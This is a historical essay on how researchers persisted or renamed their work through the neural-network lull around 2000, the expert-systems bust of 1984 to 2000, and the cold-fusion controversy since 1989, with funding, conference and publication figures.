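The best contemporary record of the second lean period is a 2003 conference paper, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. In it, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had "fallen out of favor" in the previous five years, which dates the decline to about 1998. They added that, according to the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference in 2000, papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted,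 while papers whose titles mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods were more likely to be accepted.

This was a reversal for a conference named after neural information processing, but it doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced. Papers with "neural networks" in the title may have been worse on average, especially if the strongest researchers had already moved to newer methods. An author choosing a title in 2001 would still have noticed which words were common in the titles of accepted papers.

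The rival methods had attractions. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has a single best answer that a computer can find reliably, so users did not have to worry about getting stuck on poor weights. Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, connect beliefs to evidence using probabilities, so a user could trace how a system had reached its conclusion. According to Simard and colleagues, people usually complained that neural networks seemed to require "arcane black magic" to produce good results.

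Some prominent researchers switched to these methods. Michael Jordan had belonged to the PDP group and became a leading researcher on variational methods, which approximate probabilities that take too much computation to calculate exactly. John Platt, who co-wrote the 2003 paper with two others, had invented a popular way of training support vector machines. They did not have to start again, because much of the mathematics carried over.

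Neural networks also still worked. Simard and his colleagues tested a convolutional network, which looks for the same small features everywhere in an image, on 10,000 handwritten digits. They reported an error rate of 0.4%, the best result they knew of, achieved partly by adding training images distorted as if the writer's hand had wobbled. When trained with simpler distortions, such as rotations and shifts, their network had an error rate of 0.6%, the same as the best support vector machine in their comparison. They did not report how a support vector machine would have done if trained on the images with simulated hand wobble, so the advantage may have come more from the extra data than from the network.

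Companies had less reason to follow academic fashion. Bell Labs had worked on reading handwritten digits since the mid-1980s, when the Postal Service supplied ZIP codes for training. By 1996, commercial machines were using its networks to read cheques. Computer science students were also still learning about neural networks, which were the subject of one of the 27 chapters in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook of 1995. Claims that the whole field disappeared in these years are exaggerated, as are similar claims about the 1970s.

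### CIFAR and "deep learning"

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton directed it, and its members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. CIFAR had helped bring Hinton to Toronto with a fellowship in 1987. Its programmes mainly hold regular meetings and fund research time for some members, so this one could supplement members' ordinary grants but not replace them.

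The meetings may have mattered as much as the money. The 1979 La Jolla conference and the small gatherings that followed connected isolated researchers before the first revival, and CIFAR did something similar before the next. It is hard to know how much difference this made, because three people with secure jobs who already knew each other's work would probably have kept in touch anyway.

The name "deep learning" spread during these years. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Hinton used it to refer to the many layers between a network's input and output. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, which described how to train a network one layer at a time. "Belief net" is another term for a Bayesian network, so the title placed the work in a family of methods that NIPS reviewers had favoured in 2000.

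The word "deep" described a technical change, since most networks of the 1990s had only one or two middle layers, and training a layer at a time was new. The Bayesian language also had a technical basis, because Hinton had been using probabilities in his networks since the early 1980s. But AlexNet, which made deep learning famous, did not need the layer-by-layer method. It was trained by ordinary backpropagation with far more data and computing power. By 2012, "deep learning" covered work that a researcher of 1986 would have recognised as neural networks, and the new name had probably helped that work shed a bad reputation.

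### How four researchers could afford to persist

Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on neural networks through the second lean period, and their employers did not require them to stop. Hinton was a professor at Toronto, except for three years from 1998 when he set up a neuroscience unit in London with money from a private charity. Bengio joined the University of Montreal after a postdoc at Bell Labs. Schmidhuber led a group in Lugano, Switzerland, far from the American conferences and funders.

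LeCun had industrial backing the longest. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) lists three of its four authors at AT&T's Speech and Image Processing Services Research Laboratory and the fourth, Bengio, at Montreal. An industrial laboratory could justify work on neural networks by how well they read documents, whatever academic reviewers thought of them. LeCun did not become a professor at New York University until 2003.

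A secure job lets researchers persist with an idea whether or not it is right, so professors with tenure were just as free to spend those years on ideas that went nowhere. The four also needed students willing to risk their careers on an unfashionable method. Two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet with him.

They also benefited from other people's progress in computing. Simard and his colleagues mentioned that their computers were about 30 times faster than those used for similar experiments eight years earlier. In 1987, Sejnowski had pointed out that the cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years. If that continued, he calculated, $3 million would buy the processing power of a brain by about 2015, although he doubted that existing technology could get there. A neural-network researcher who believed that the main obstacle was computing power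 could therefore expect this obstacle to shrink even if nobody funded the field. Rosenblatt could not rely on such a trend to solve the training problem, which needed a new idea.

### People the story leaves out

Werbos found backpropagation more than a decade before it became famous and got little credit for it at the time. He moved to the National Science Foundation, which was funding neural networks by 1989. Parker is even less well known. Sepp Hochreiter, who invented a widely used network for sequences with Schmidhuber in the 1990s, later ran an institute of bioinformatics in Austria. These three are still easy to trace because they published something that turned out to be important. It would be much harder to trace a student who, for example, failed to get a neural-network paper accepted in 2001 and took a job in a bank.

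The researchers who kept working on support vector machines and other statistical methods after 2012 also persisted. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines machine learning after AlexNet, when deep networks began to replace those methods, and finds that persistent researchers could lose impact. Many of them had reasonably chosen their methods around 2000, when the evidence favoured them. They also kept working on an approach they believed in after it went out of fashion, which people now praise Hinton for doing.

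## The expert-systems bust, 1984 to 2000

In the late 1980s, as neural networks were coming back into fashion, a much larger business based on symbolic AI began to fail. It sold expert systems, along with software tools and special computers for building them. Companies quickly lost interest, and many of their programmers went on doing similar work without calling it AI. There is little sign that senior university researchers left the field.

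### The 1984 panel

The best-known warning came at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a panel by describing a worst case for the next five years, in which the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme would collapse because its self-driving vehicles did not work. Japan's Fifth Generation project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter". He thought even a milder version was unlikely, but wanted the field to discipline itself to prevent it.

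Later accounts often change who gave this warning. A Medley of Potpourri's *AI winter* (2021), an encyclopedia-style article, attributes it to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky. The printed discussion, *The Dark Ages of AI* by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), shows that Minsky wasn't on the panel, though he may have said something similar elsewhere.

Schank, also of Yale and on the panel, was more worried than McDermott. He said that big companies were setting up AI groups whose members had often only read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, and company presidents to complain to people near the top of the Defense Department. He also thought that research was losing people to business. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for science than scientists to spend it on, and could not raise their salaries.

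John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed the most famous commercial expert system, expected disappointed customers to become better informed and carry on rather than withdraw support. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would last. When someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had cut back its speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of the same thing happening again at "nil".

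Another audience member, a mathematician, recalled that his field had trained too many PhDs in the 1960s, and suggested that AI researchers could call themselves computer scientists if the jobs ran out. Another, who worked for a very large company, said his four-person AI group was already dropping the term "AI" and replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" to keep expectations down. Some renaming therefore began at the height of the boom, before anyone had lost funding.

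### Why the business failed

At the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), John McDermott's program XCON turned a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a configuration the factory could build. A rule in such a program might add a controller to any order that included a disk drive but no controller for it. The first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

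But XCON needed constant updating. After seven years it had about 6,200 rules, and DEC was changing roughly half of them every year. Each change could affect when other rules applied, so the program became harder to modify as it grew. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

DEC could probably afford this. Even at $150,000 a person, a generous guess for the time, 59 people would have cost less than $9 million a year. Even if the claimed savings were several times too high, the real savings would have covered that. But few other companies had a problem as large and repetitive as configuring VAX computers. Many firms bought the software expecting to need fewer experts, then found that they had to hire new ones to maintain it. A shortage of AI specialists had also pushed up the wages those specialists could command.

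Most companies selling expert-system software sold "shells", which contained the machinery for applying rules but no rules. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, points out that gathering the rules was the main expense, so customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their business. Expert systems were also unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered, and they couldn't learn. Some addressed only a small part of the user's job. A program that diagnosed illnesses well would not have saved doctors much time, because diagnosis takes up little of their day.

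Haigh compares this market with the one for relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both technologies came out of academic and industrial laboratories at about the same time and attracted start-ups with university connections. The database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. Oracle and its competitors later added rule processing to their products, so the technique survived without an expert-systems company to sell it.

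Another group of companies sold Lisp machines, workstations designed to run Lisp programs efficiently. MIT researchers had started two of these companies, and Texas Instruments sold a competing machine. As Senator explains, Lisp machines lost to general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo, which cost far less and had many more customers. Programmers also moved from Lisp to languages such as C and C++. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory and wrote the leading AI textbook of the 1980s, wrote textbooks on several of these languages. Lisp programmers could adapt by learning another language much more easily than a company that depended entirely on a Lisp processor could change its business.

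### DARPA's retreat

DARPA had promoted Strategic Computing to Congress in 1983 by promising military applications. The agency assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers improved. The speech research went well, but most of the rest disappointed. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned the program's main project, an autonomous land vehicle. Its leaders then moved computer research towards high-performance numerical computing, according to the history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman that Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM.

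Technical failure was only part of the reason, since the Reagan administration was also cutting budgets. Some of the researchers carried on, such as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab group, which had received money from the vehicle programme and whose work became an important basis for later self-driving cars. But DARPA's change of direction left AI researchers with a weaker claim on its money than researchers working on fast numerical computers.

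### Who stopped coming

By Haigh's account, combined attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 to about 1999. The American conference was still very large in 1988, with 5,588 paying attendees and more than 1,700 exhibitor staff from 96 vendors (AAAI, 1988). Yearly totals also vary unevenly because the main international conference met only every other year.

Most of these people were probably not researchers. Research scientists made up 14% of attendees in 1988, and professors and other teachers 8%. About a quarter of attendees gave no occupation, so the two groups made up roughly 29% of those who answered. The others were mostly engineers, managers, programmers and consultants. If all of them had stopped coming, attendance would have fallen by about 70% even if every scientist and professor had stayed. That is an extreme case, since some of the engineers surely did research, but it shows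 that the attendance figures are weak evidence about researchers.

The association's accounts show more about who left. The table compares its surplus or loss on four activities in 1987 (AAAI 1988) and 1992 (AAAI 1993).

| Activity | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibits | $380,086 | $11,093 |
| Tutorials | $594,434 | $87,283 |
| *AI Magazine* | $102,049 | −$138,634 |
| Memberships | $319,208 | $306,285 |

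The surplus from exhibits almost disappeared, and the surplus from tutorials fell by 85%. Companies were the main customers for exhibit stands and probably paid for many of the tutorial seats. The surplus from memberships hardly changed, partly because the association had raised its standard fee from $25 to $40. The 1987 membership surplus alone equalled about 12,800 fees of $25, while the entire membership income of 1992 equalled about 11,150 fees of $40. The comparison is rough because students and libraries paid different rates, but it suggests that the association lost some members and kept most.

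In March 1993, the association's treasurer told its council that exhibit revenue had "plummeted" because industry was turning to other areas, and that membership had fallen for two years. Attendance at its spring symposium, a smaller meeting for researchers, was only "down somewhat".

These figures come from an American association, and the winter may have been milder or absent elsewhere. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He warns that histories in English have treated AI as an almost entirely British and American project.

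### Start-ups, corporate groups and universities

The start-ups took much longer to disappear than Drew McDermott's worst case implied. Senator names four prominent ones, none of which still exists:

- Carnegie Group, which John McDermott had founded, was independent until a British firm bought it in 1998.
- Inference Corporation lasted until a buyer took it over in 1999.
- Teknowledge spun off its government business and stopped operating some time between 2007 and 2010.
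- IntelliCorp moved its main product to ordinary personal computers and sold its assets in 2019.

These dates don't show how many AI specialists still worked at each company, since a company can keep its name while losing most of its staff. In 1993 Carnegie Group offered to sponsor an award at the AAAI applications conference, but it could spare only $1,000.

Peter Hart's career shows how easily a well-known researcher could move between types of employer. After turning from robots to expert systems, he ran an AI laboratory for Schlumberger, an oil-services company. In 1983 he and Richard Duda, a former SRI colleague, started Syntelligence to provide expert-system services. Hart remembered that a new company seemed to appear every week. Only his move away from robots was a response to lost funding. He made his later moves while demand for people like him was rising, so his career is better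 evidence about booms than about busts.

Corporate AI groups lost their status fastest. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that they could no longer expect to get resources by calling their work AI, and that some continued under other names. Many of their members had probably been programmers before the boom and could return to ordinary software work. Schank had objected that such people didn't know enough AI, but their limited knowledge of the field also meant they had less to lose by leaving it.

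Universities changed more slowly. Haigh's account suggests that scarcer grants hurt students and postdocs more than established faculty, which fits modern evidence that much of the harm from funding cuts falls on trainees. But the four AI academics at the University of Manchester, where Haigh studied in the early 1990s, still had postdocs and funded doctoral students. In 1991 the model curriculum of the main American computing societies listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should cover. Professors who taught a required subject had some protection when their grants ran out.

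The senior people at the association's council meeting in March 1993 had also stayed. They included John McCarthy, Nils Nilsson and Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems. Pat Hayes, who had left Edinburgh in the 1970s, ran the meeting. A council naturally consists of people who haven't left, so this is weak evidence about professors in general.

The boom had drawn talented people out of universities, according to Schank. By making industry less attractive, the bust could plausibly have sent some of them back or kept new PhDs from leaving, but nobody seems to have traced enough careers to measure the effect.

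### New names

Senator recalls that researchers who wanted to avoid the term "AI" in proposals used terms such as "machine intelligence", "decision support" and "optimization" instead. Whether a new name concealed old work depends on the case. One test is whether someone trained in the methods of 1985 could have done the later job with little retraining.

In the 1990s, what had been expert systems became known as "business logic" or "business rules", but the work stayed mostly the same. Programmers had to connect their rules to large company databases, which took new engineering but no new theory of how to represent knowledge. Network security also relied on rules of this kind.

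"Knowledge-based system" was an older term with its own technical meaning, which Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explained using payroll. An ordinary payroll program contains tax rules, but a programmer has built them into the steps for calculating pay and would have to rewrite them to produce tax advice. A knowledge-based system stores the rules separately, so it can use them for more than one purpose. The term was also more modest than "expert system" because it did not imply that the program was as good as a human expert. A company that switched to it in 1984 could therefore be both describing its product accurately and protecting itself from disappointment.

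In 1993 the AAAI advertised its applications conference to businesses as "Intelligent Systems at Work", though it had not decided whether to adopt the name officially. Submissions had dropped significantly that year. Senator counted words in the titles of papers at this conference, which accepted only systems already in use. "Expert" appeared in 21 of 73 titles from 1989 to 1991 and in 16 of 86 from 1992 to 1996, while "knowledge" stayed at just under a fifth. The old label became less common but didn't disappear, at least among people still presenting at an AI conference. Anyone who had fully renamed their work would probably have presented it elsewhere.

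The idea behind the word "agents" was partly new. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on its own to reach a goal. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, trace the idea to distributed AI, an older field in which several programs solve a problem together. In the 1990s the World Wide Web gave such programs new uses, such as searching for information or bargains on a user's behalf. One specialist warned in 1996 that an information business might be committing commercial suicide if it ignored agents. Three years later he and a colleague conceded that expectations had been too high. Researchers who had adopted the word to escape a disappointed market could soon face the same problem again.

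In 1998, the University of Edinburgh merged its AI department with computer science and cognitive science to form a new School of Informatics. Because this was a merger, the new name is poor evidence that anyone was embarrassed by the old one. But a list of AI departments would show Edinburgh's closing that year, even though its researchers had hardly moved.

"Machine learning" usually described a different method, in which a program learns from data and nobody has to interview an expert. In 1987 the association was already grouping papers on learning with papers on gathering knowledge, presumably because researchers hoped that learning would make gathering knowledge less laborious. It also gave $8,000 to a 1993 summer school on connectionist models. But many machine-learning researchers came to prefer their own meetings. The association began sponsoring a data-mining conference in 1995,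 and the conference became independent in 1999. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that the organiser of Europe's main AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to join his programme committee in 2011, but few were interested.

Renaming makes publication counts hard to interpret. In *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022) analysed 257,000 papers and classed expert systems as a declining theme in every period from 1990 onwards. They attribute this to researchers turning to probabilistic methods. But they collected only papers that mentioned artificial intelligence, machine learning, deep learning or data science in the title or abstract, so they would have missed a 1996 paper on business rules that used none of these terms. The decline therefore probably reflects some researchers changing methods and others renaming their work.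 The study did not follow individual authors, which would have helped to separate the two.

### The turn to probability

Probability changed what many AI researchers did. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to each conclusion, but they calculated it by fairly arbitrary rules. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had been an expert on search methods, began developing a better approach in the mid-1980s. His Bayesian networks use new evidence to update every belief that depends on it.

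Suppose a warning light comes on if a pump is faulty, if the light's own sensor is faulty, or if both are. Each fault has a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the other. The chance that the light is on is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

and the chance that the pump is faulty, given that the light is on, is

0.10 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53

If a mechanic then finds that the sensor is faulty, the chance that the pump is faulty falls back to 10%, because the faulty sensor is enough to explain the light. The network makes this correction automatically. A simple rule such as "if the light is on, conclude with 53% confidence that the pump is faulty" would still give 53%, unless somebody had written another rule for this case.

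Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook of 1995, said that leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps took up probability within a few years of Pearl's work. They stayed in AI but changed their methods, and they needed new skills because knowing how to interview a doctor and write rules doesn't prepare anyone to estimate probabilities.

IBM's speech group reached probability by a different route. In the 1970s the company wanted new uses for its mainframe computers, and Fred Jelinek's group set out to turn speech into text. For a recorded sound S, the program looks for the sequence of words W that gives the largest value of

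P(W) × P(S | W)

The first term is the probability that somebody would say those words, and the second is the probability that the words would produce that sound. The program estimates the first partly by counting which words follow which. If "breach" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of texts and "of" comes next 900 times, the program gives "of" a probability of 0.9 after "breach". This helps it choose "breach of" over "breach off" without rules of grammar.

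The method needed a lot of text, which was hard to find before the Web. IBM got 100 million words from legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. His group applied similar methods to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream language research.

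Pearl and the IBM group had both started before the bust, so the bust can't have caused the turn to probability, though it may have sped it up. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for others. A student choosing a topic in 1990 could see that expert systems were in trouble and the statistical systems were improving. The IBM researchers had less at stake in AI's reputation, because their employer had never classed their work as AI.

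### Cyc

Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, kept to the original programme. He thought that expert systems failed outside their specialties because they lacked common sense. With Cyc, he wanted to give a computer enough everyday knowledge that it could learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would require writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge, which would take about 2,000 person-years.

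Lenat found a patient sponsor in MCC, a consortium of American companies that the government supported in response to Japan's computing plans. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that MCC gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Those figures seem too high for Cyc alone and may be for the whole consortium. Four hundred people working from 1983 until MCC began to fall apart in 1994 would have supplied 4,400 person-years, more than twice what Lenat thought he needed.

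Cyc continued under a private company after MCC closed, and now contains about 30 million rules. Haigh judges that Lenat did not achieve his larger vision, partly because nobody could build a single consistent body of everyday knowledge on that scale. The company has still found customers for what it built, and Lenat never had to rename his project or give up his aim.

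## Cold fusion since 1989: persistence without a revival

Cold-fusion researchers have persisted for nearly as long as Doug Lenat's Cyc project, but they have no product to sell and no experiment that most physicists accept. They had strong convictions, loyal sponsors and their own meetings, as neural-network researchers did before AlexNet proved them right. Cold fusion's failure to revive despite this support suggests that such things don't usually lead to vindication.

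### The claim and its rejection

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah. They had passed an electric current through heavy water to drive deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, from the water into a palladium electrode. They said the cell then gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

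Physicists had good reasons to doubt cold fusion. Deuterium nuclei repel each other, and at room temperature they almost never get close enough to fuse. About half of all deuterium fusions also release a neutron, so one watt of heat from ordinary fusion would come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone in the room. Nobody detected anywhere near that many.

Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, and most found nothing. At a physics meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, researchers from Caltech criticised the heat measurements and the lack of control experiments. In November a Department of Energy panel advised against special funding but favoured modest support for careful experiments through ordinary grants. Its co-chair, Norman Ramsey, had threatened to resign unless the panel added a preamble admitting that it could not categorically disprove every claim.

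Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that scientists judged cold fusion much too quickly. They call their history "partial", meaning incomplete and also biased, since two of them work on a government-funded project in the field. They point out that Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to replicate the experiment exactly. The pair also reported excess heat from only 10% to 20% of their electrodes, while a well-known failed replication at MIT tested just one electrode.

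The arithmetic supports them on this point. If the effect is real and 15% of electrodes produce it, a test of one electrode will still fail 85% of the time. Someone who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true should therefore lower that only to 46% after one failure, but to about 4% after 19 failures in a row.

But this works only if failed experiments count as evidence against the claim. Ramsey warned in his preamble that people could dismiss any good experiment that found nothing as "merely not working for unknown reasons", and a researcher who reasons like this never has to stop.

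### How quickly people came and went

The chemist Dieter Britz, of Aarhus University, kept a bibliography of cold fusion from 1989 to 2012. *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (Ackermann, 2006) used it to count publications up to 2001. The table shows selected years.

| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1989 | 246 |
| 1990 | 320 |
| 1991 | 177 |
| 1992 | 96 |
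| 1994 | 65 |
| 1996 | 73 |
| 1998 | 53 |
| 2001 | 20 |

More than half of the 1,309 publications appeared in the first three years. Ackermann reported that the number of authors rose and fell almost exactly in step with the number of publications, but plotted authors as percentages and gave no yearly headcounts.

Most of these authors probably never meant to make a career of cold fusion. They tested a surprising claim, published what they found and went back to their usual work. The figures also understate the persisters' activity, because they leave out most of what the persisters presented at their own conferences. Britz covered mainstream journals, according to New Energy Times' *The Britz "Cold Fusion" Bibliography and Related Indexes*, and only 51 of the items Ackermann counted appeared outside journals.

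Ackermann compared cold fusion with polywater, a supposed new form of water that Soviet chemists reported in 1962. Publications on polywater peaked at 132 in 1970 and stopped after 1974. Boris Deryagin, its main champion, had conceded in 1973 that impurities explained it. Fleischmann and Pons never made a similar concession, and papers on cold fusion kept appearing.

### Who stayed

Bart Simon's *Undead Science* (2002), the main sociological study, argues that cold fusion died for mainstream scientists but lives on in a parallel community. According to Britz's review of the book, that community includes researchers who divert grant money from other work, retired scientists working at home, and amateurs. Some of the best-known people who persisted also worked for companies or governments.

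- *Fleischmann and Pons* moved to France in 1992 to work in a laboratory that Toyota's research arm paid for. It ended the work in 1998.
- *Michael McKubre* had worked with Fleischmann in Southampton in the 1970s. He ran experiments in the 1990s at SRI International, the successor to the institute that built Shakey.
- *Julian Schwinger*, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, worked on a theory of cold fusion until he died in 1994. He resigned from the American Physical Society after reviewers for its leading journal treated his first paper on the subject with what he called contempt.
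- *Yasuhiro Iwamura* worked on the subject at Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. In 2015 he moved to a joint laboratory that Tohoku University had set up with Clean Planet, a private company.
- *Graham Hubler* spent about 40 years in US naval research laboratories. He then directed a cold-fusion institute at the University of Missouri that had started in 2012 with $5.5 million from donors.
- *Jean-Paul Biberian*, a French physicist, has worked on cold fusion for three decades and now has a 36-square-metre laboratory in his home. He told Ventura (2026), in *Cold Fusion & LENR*, that ten grams of metal powder had given him ten watts of excess heat. That is his own report, on a website sympathetic to the field.

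Few of these people needed cold fusion to get their next job. Schwinger already had his Nobel Prize, and a retired scientist with a pension does not need to impress a hiring committee. A new PhD would have risked much more. Pioneers of neural networks had often started as students, but cold fusion seems to have relied heavily on people who were already established in 1989. These are prominent cases, however, and may not be typical.

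Some people entered the field because someone asked them to investigate. David Nagel, a manager at the US Naval Research Laboratory, told Ventura that an associate director had summoned him from the swimming pool the day after the press conference. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent Robert Duncan, a University of Missouri physicist and an expert in measuring energy, to inspect a laboratory in Israel. Duncan had assumed that cold fusion was debunked, but came back convinced that the excess heat was real. He said that an angry professor then telephoned him, refused to go through the data and called people like him charlatans. Duncan was a vice chancellor, senior enough to withstand such criticism, and went on to found the institute that Hubler directed.

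Company money let researchers continue without having to persuade a research council to fund them, but it also encouraged secrecy. McKubre complained in 2017 that the pursuit of fame and wealth had stifled collaboration, and admitted that he had concealed results himself. Mitsubishi Corporation has invested in Clean Planet, which plans to build boilers with the manufacturer Miura but has not released a working reactor that outsiders could test.

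### Their own conferences and a new name

Researchers who continued working on cold fusion held their first international conference in Salt Lake City in 1990 and had held more than 20 by 2019. They also founded a society, whose journal had reached its 29th volume by then. They needed somewhere to publish because mainstream journals rarely accepted their papers and the preprint server arXiv refused them for many years.

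The physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides, described the effects of this isolation in 1994. The cold fusion researchers' fourth conference looked like any other scientific meeting, but because they felt under siege, they were reluctant to criticise each other, and weak work went unchallenged. Critics could attend the meetings, and John Huizenga, the other co-chair of the Department of Energy panel and a leading sceptic, did so for several years.

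McKubre made a more specific complaint in 2008. As far as he knew, only one group had tried to copy the original experiment exactly in the 19 years since it was announced. That group, a French team, reported in 1996 that it had found little or no excess heat in cooler cells and up to 150% in boiling ones. Heat is particularly hard to measure in a boiling cell, because steam can carry away droplets of liquid, and the lost water then looks like extra evaporation. A field that wanted to settle its central question should surely have made exact copies its first task.

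Many researchers also stopped calling the work cold fusion and now call it "low-energy nuclear reactions" (LENR), while some have preferred "condensed matter nuclear science" since 2002. Both names avoid a phrase that had become a joke. They also leave open whether the supposed reaction is fusion, which is reasonable when nobody knows the mechanism. In 2016 Michael Brooks wrote in New Scientist that substantial sums were going into LENR, but that people would not hear the words "cold fusion". The renaming was never complete, since the international conference kept the old name.

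The Department of Energy reviewed the subject again in 2004, at the researchers' request, and remained unconvinced despite the new name. Only a third of the 18 reviewers found the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions at least somewhat convincing. Nearly all the reviewers thought funding agencies should consider good individual proposals, as the 1989 panel had. Some researchers complained that money was as hard to get as before.

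### Google's programme

Google paid for the first large attempt by outsiders to re-examine cold fusion. The programme began in 2015, funded about 30 researchers on a dozen projects, and stayed confidential until 2019. It cost about $10 million, according to Pocketmags' *Google funds cold fusion research*.

Berlinguette, Chiang, Munday and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that their efforts "have yet to yield any evidence of such an effect". They found no anomaly without an ordinary explanation. But they argued that the dismissal of 1989 might have been premature, because nobody had reliably created the conditions that cold fusion is supposed to need. McKubre's group, for example, had detected excess heat only when the palladium held more than a certain amount of hydrogen. Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, who led the report, told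 Discover (*What Is Cold Fusion?*) that this state is too unstable for reliable measurements.

Messinger and colleagues object that these experiments were not exact copies either, because the original instructions were still incomplete. That may be true, but after 30 years it weakens the claim as well as the tests. If only the original experimenters could have produced the effect, nobody else has much reason to believe in it.

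The report also helped the field recruit. Jonah Messinger, the lead author of *Gatekeeping*, has said it introduced him to the subject. The European Union awarded nearly €10 million to two projects from 2020, and the description of one cited Google's interest.

### ARPA-E and the beam experiments

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for risky energy research, announced $10 million for eight LENR projects in February 2023. It wanted to find out whether the field had any promise or rule it out (Nuclear News, *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions*, 2023). The agency encouraged teams to look for neutrons and other radiation, because a measurement error is less easily mistaken for radiation than for a little extra heat. Some of the money went to committed researchers, including Duncan, whose laboratory at Texas Tech University received $1.15 million to make materials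 and detect radiation for the other teams (ARPA-E, 2025).

Two recent experiments have produced real fusion in metals, but by firing deuterium ions at them. Physicists have known this works since Mark Oliphant and Ernest Rutherford did it in 1934. In 2025 Berlinguette's group fired ions at one side of a palladium target and used electrochemistry to push in more deuterium from the other. Shavit's *Thunderbird Reactor* reports that the extra deuterium raised the fusion rate by about 15%. The group measured neutrons rather than heat, and the device came nowhere near producing useful power.

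The second experiment, published in July 2026, had a more surprising result. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory fired ions at palladium and titanium foils and gradually lowered the energy of the beam. The fusion rate should have kept falling steeply, but below about 2,000 electronvolts it levelled off at more than 10¹⁸ times the rate predicted for isolated nuclei, according to Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (2026). ARPA-E funded the work, according to Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter*.

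That factor is so large because the predicted rate is so small. If theory predicted one fusion every 32 billion years, a rate 10¹⁸ times higher would be about one fusion a second, which would produce less than a trillionth of a watt.

Neither experiment confirms the claim of Fleischmann and Pons, who used no beam and reported heat that an ordinary laboratory could measure. A 2,000-electronvolt ion has about 50,000 times the average energy of an atom at room temperature.

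Konrad Czerski of the University of Szczecin in Poland, whose group had seen a similar plateau, disputes the American explanation. The Americans think damage near the foil's surface helps electrons shield the nuclei from each other. Czerski thinks the plateau comes from deuterium fusing at ordinary thermal energies. If he is right, the result is closer to the idea behind cold fusion, but the rate is still far too low to explain the heat reported in 1989.

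### What kept the field alive

The people behind the beam experiments were mostly newcomers. Jeremy Munday and Thomas Schenkel, who led the 2026 work, came to the subject through Google's programme, and Berlinguette has said that he knew too little about it before 2015 to have an opinion. They also changed the question, from whether a cell gives off unexplained heat to how a metal affects the rate of fusion. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball calls Berlinguette's team vindicated, referring to their argument that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying. If this research becomes a respectable field called LENR, historians could easily credit the 1989 researchers who persisted with having been right, even though they were asking a different question.

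Messinger and colleagues argue that a cheap source of clean energy would be so valuable that it deserves investigation even if it is unlikely to exist. This is a better argument for persistence than the persisters' own conviction, and a good reason to pay for some careful tests. But it would be equally good if cold fusion were false, and it provides no basis for deciding how many failed tests should be enough.

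Cold fusion is one case, so we can't infer from it how often researchers who persist turn out to be right. But any estimate that draws on Geoffrey Hinton's career should also include McKubre's. Loyalty, separate institutions and a new name have kept cold fusion research going for 37 years, and could have done so whether or not its central claim was true.

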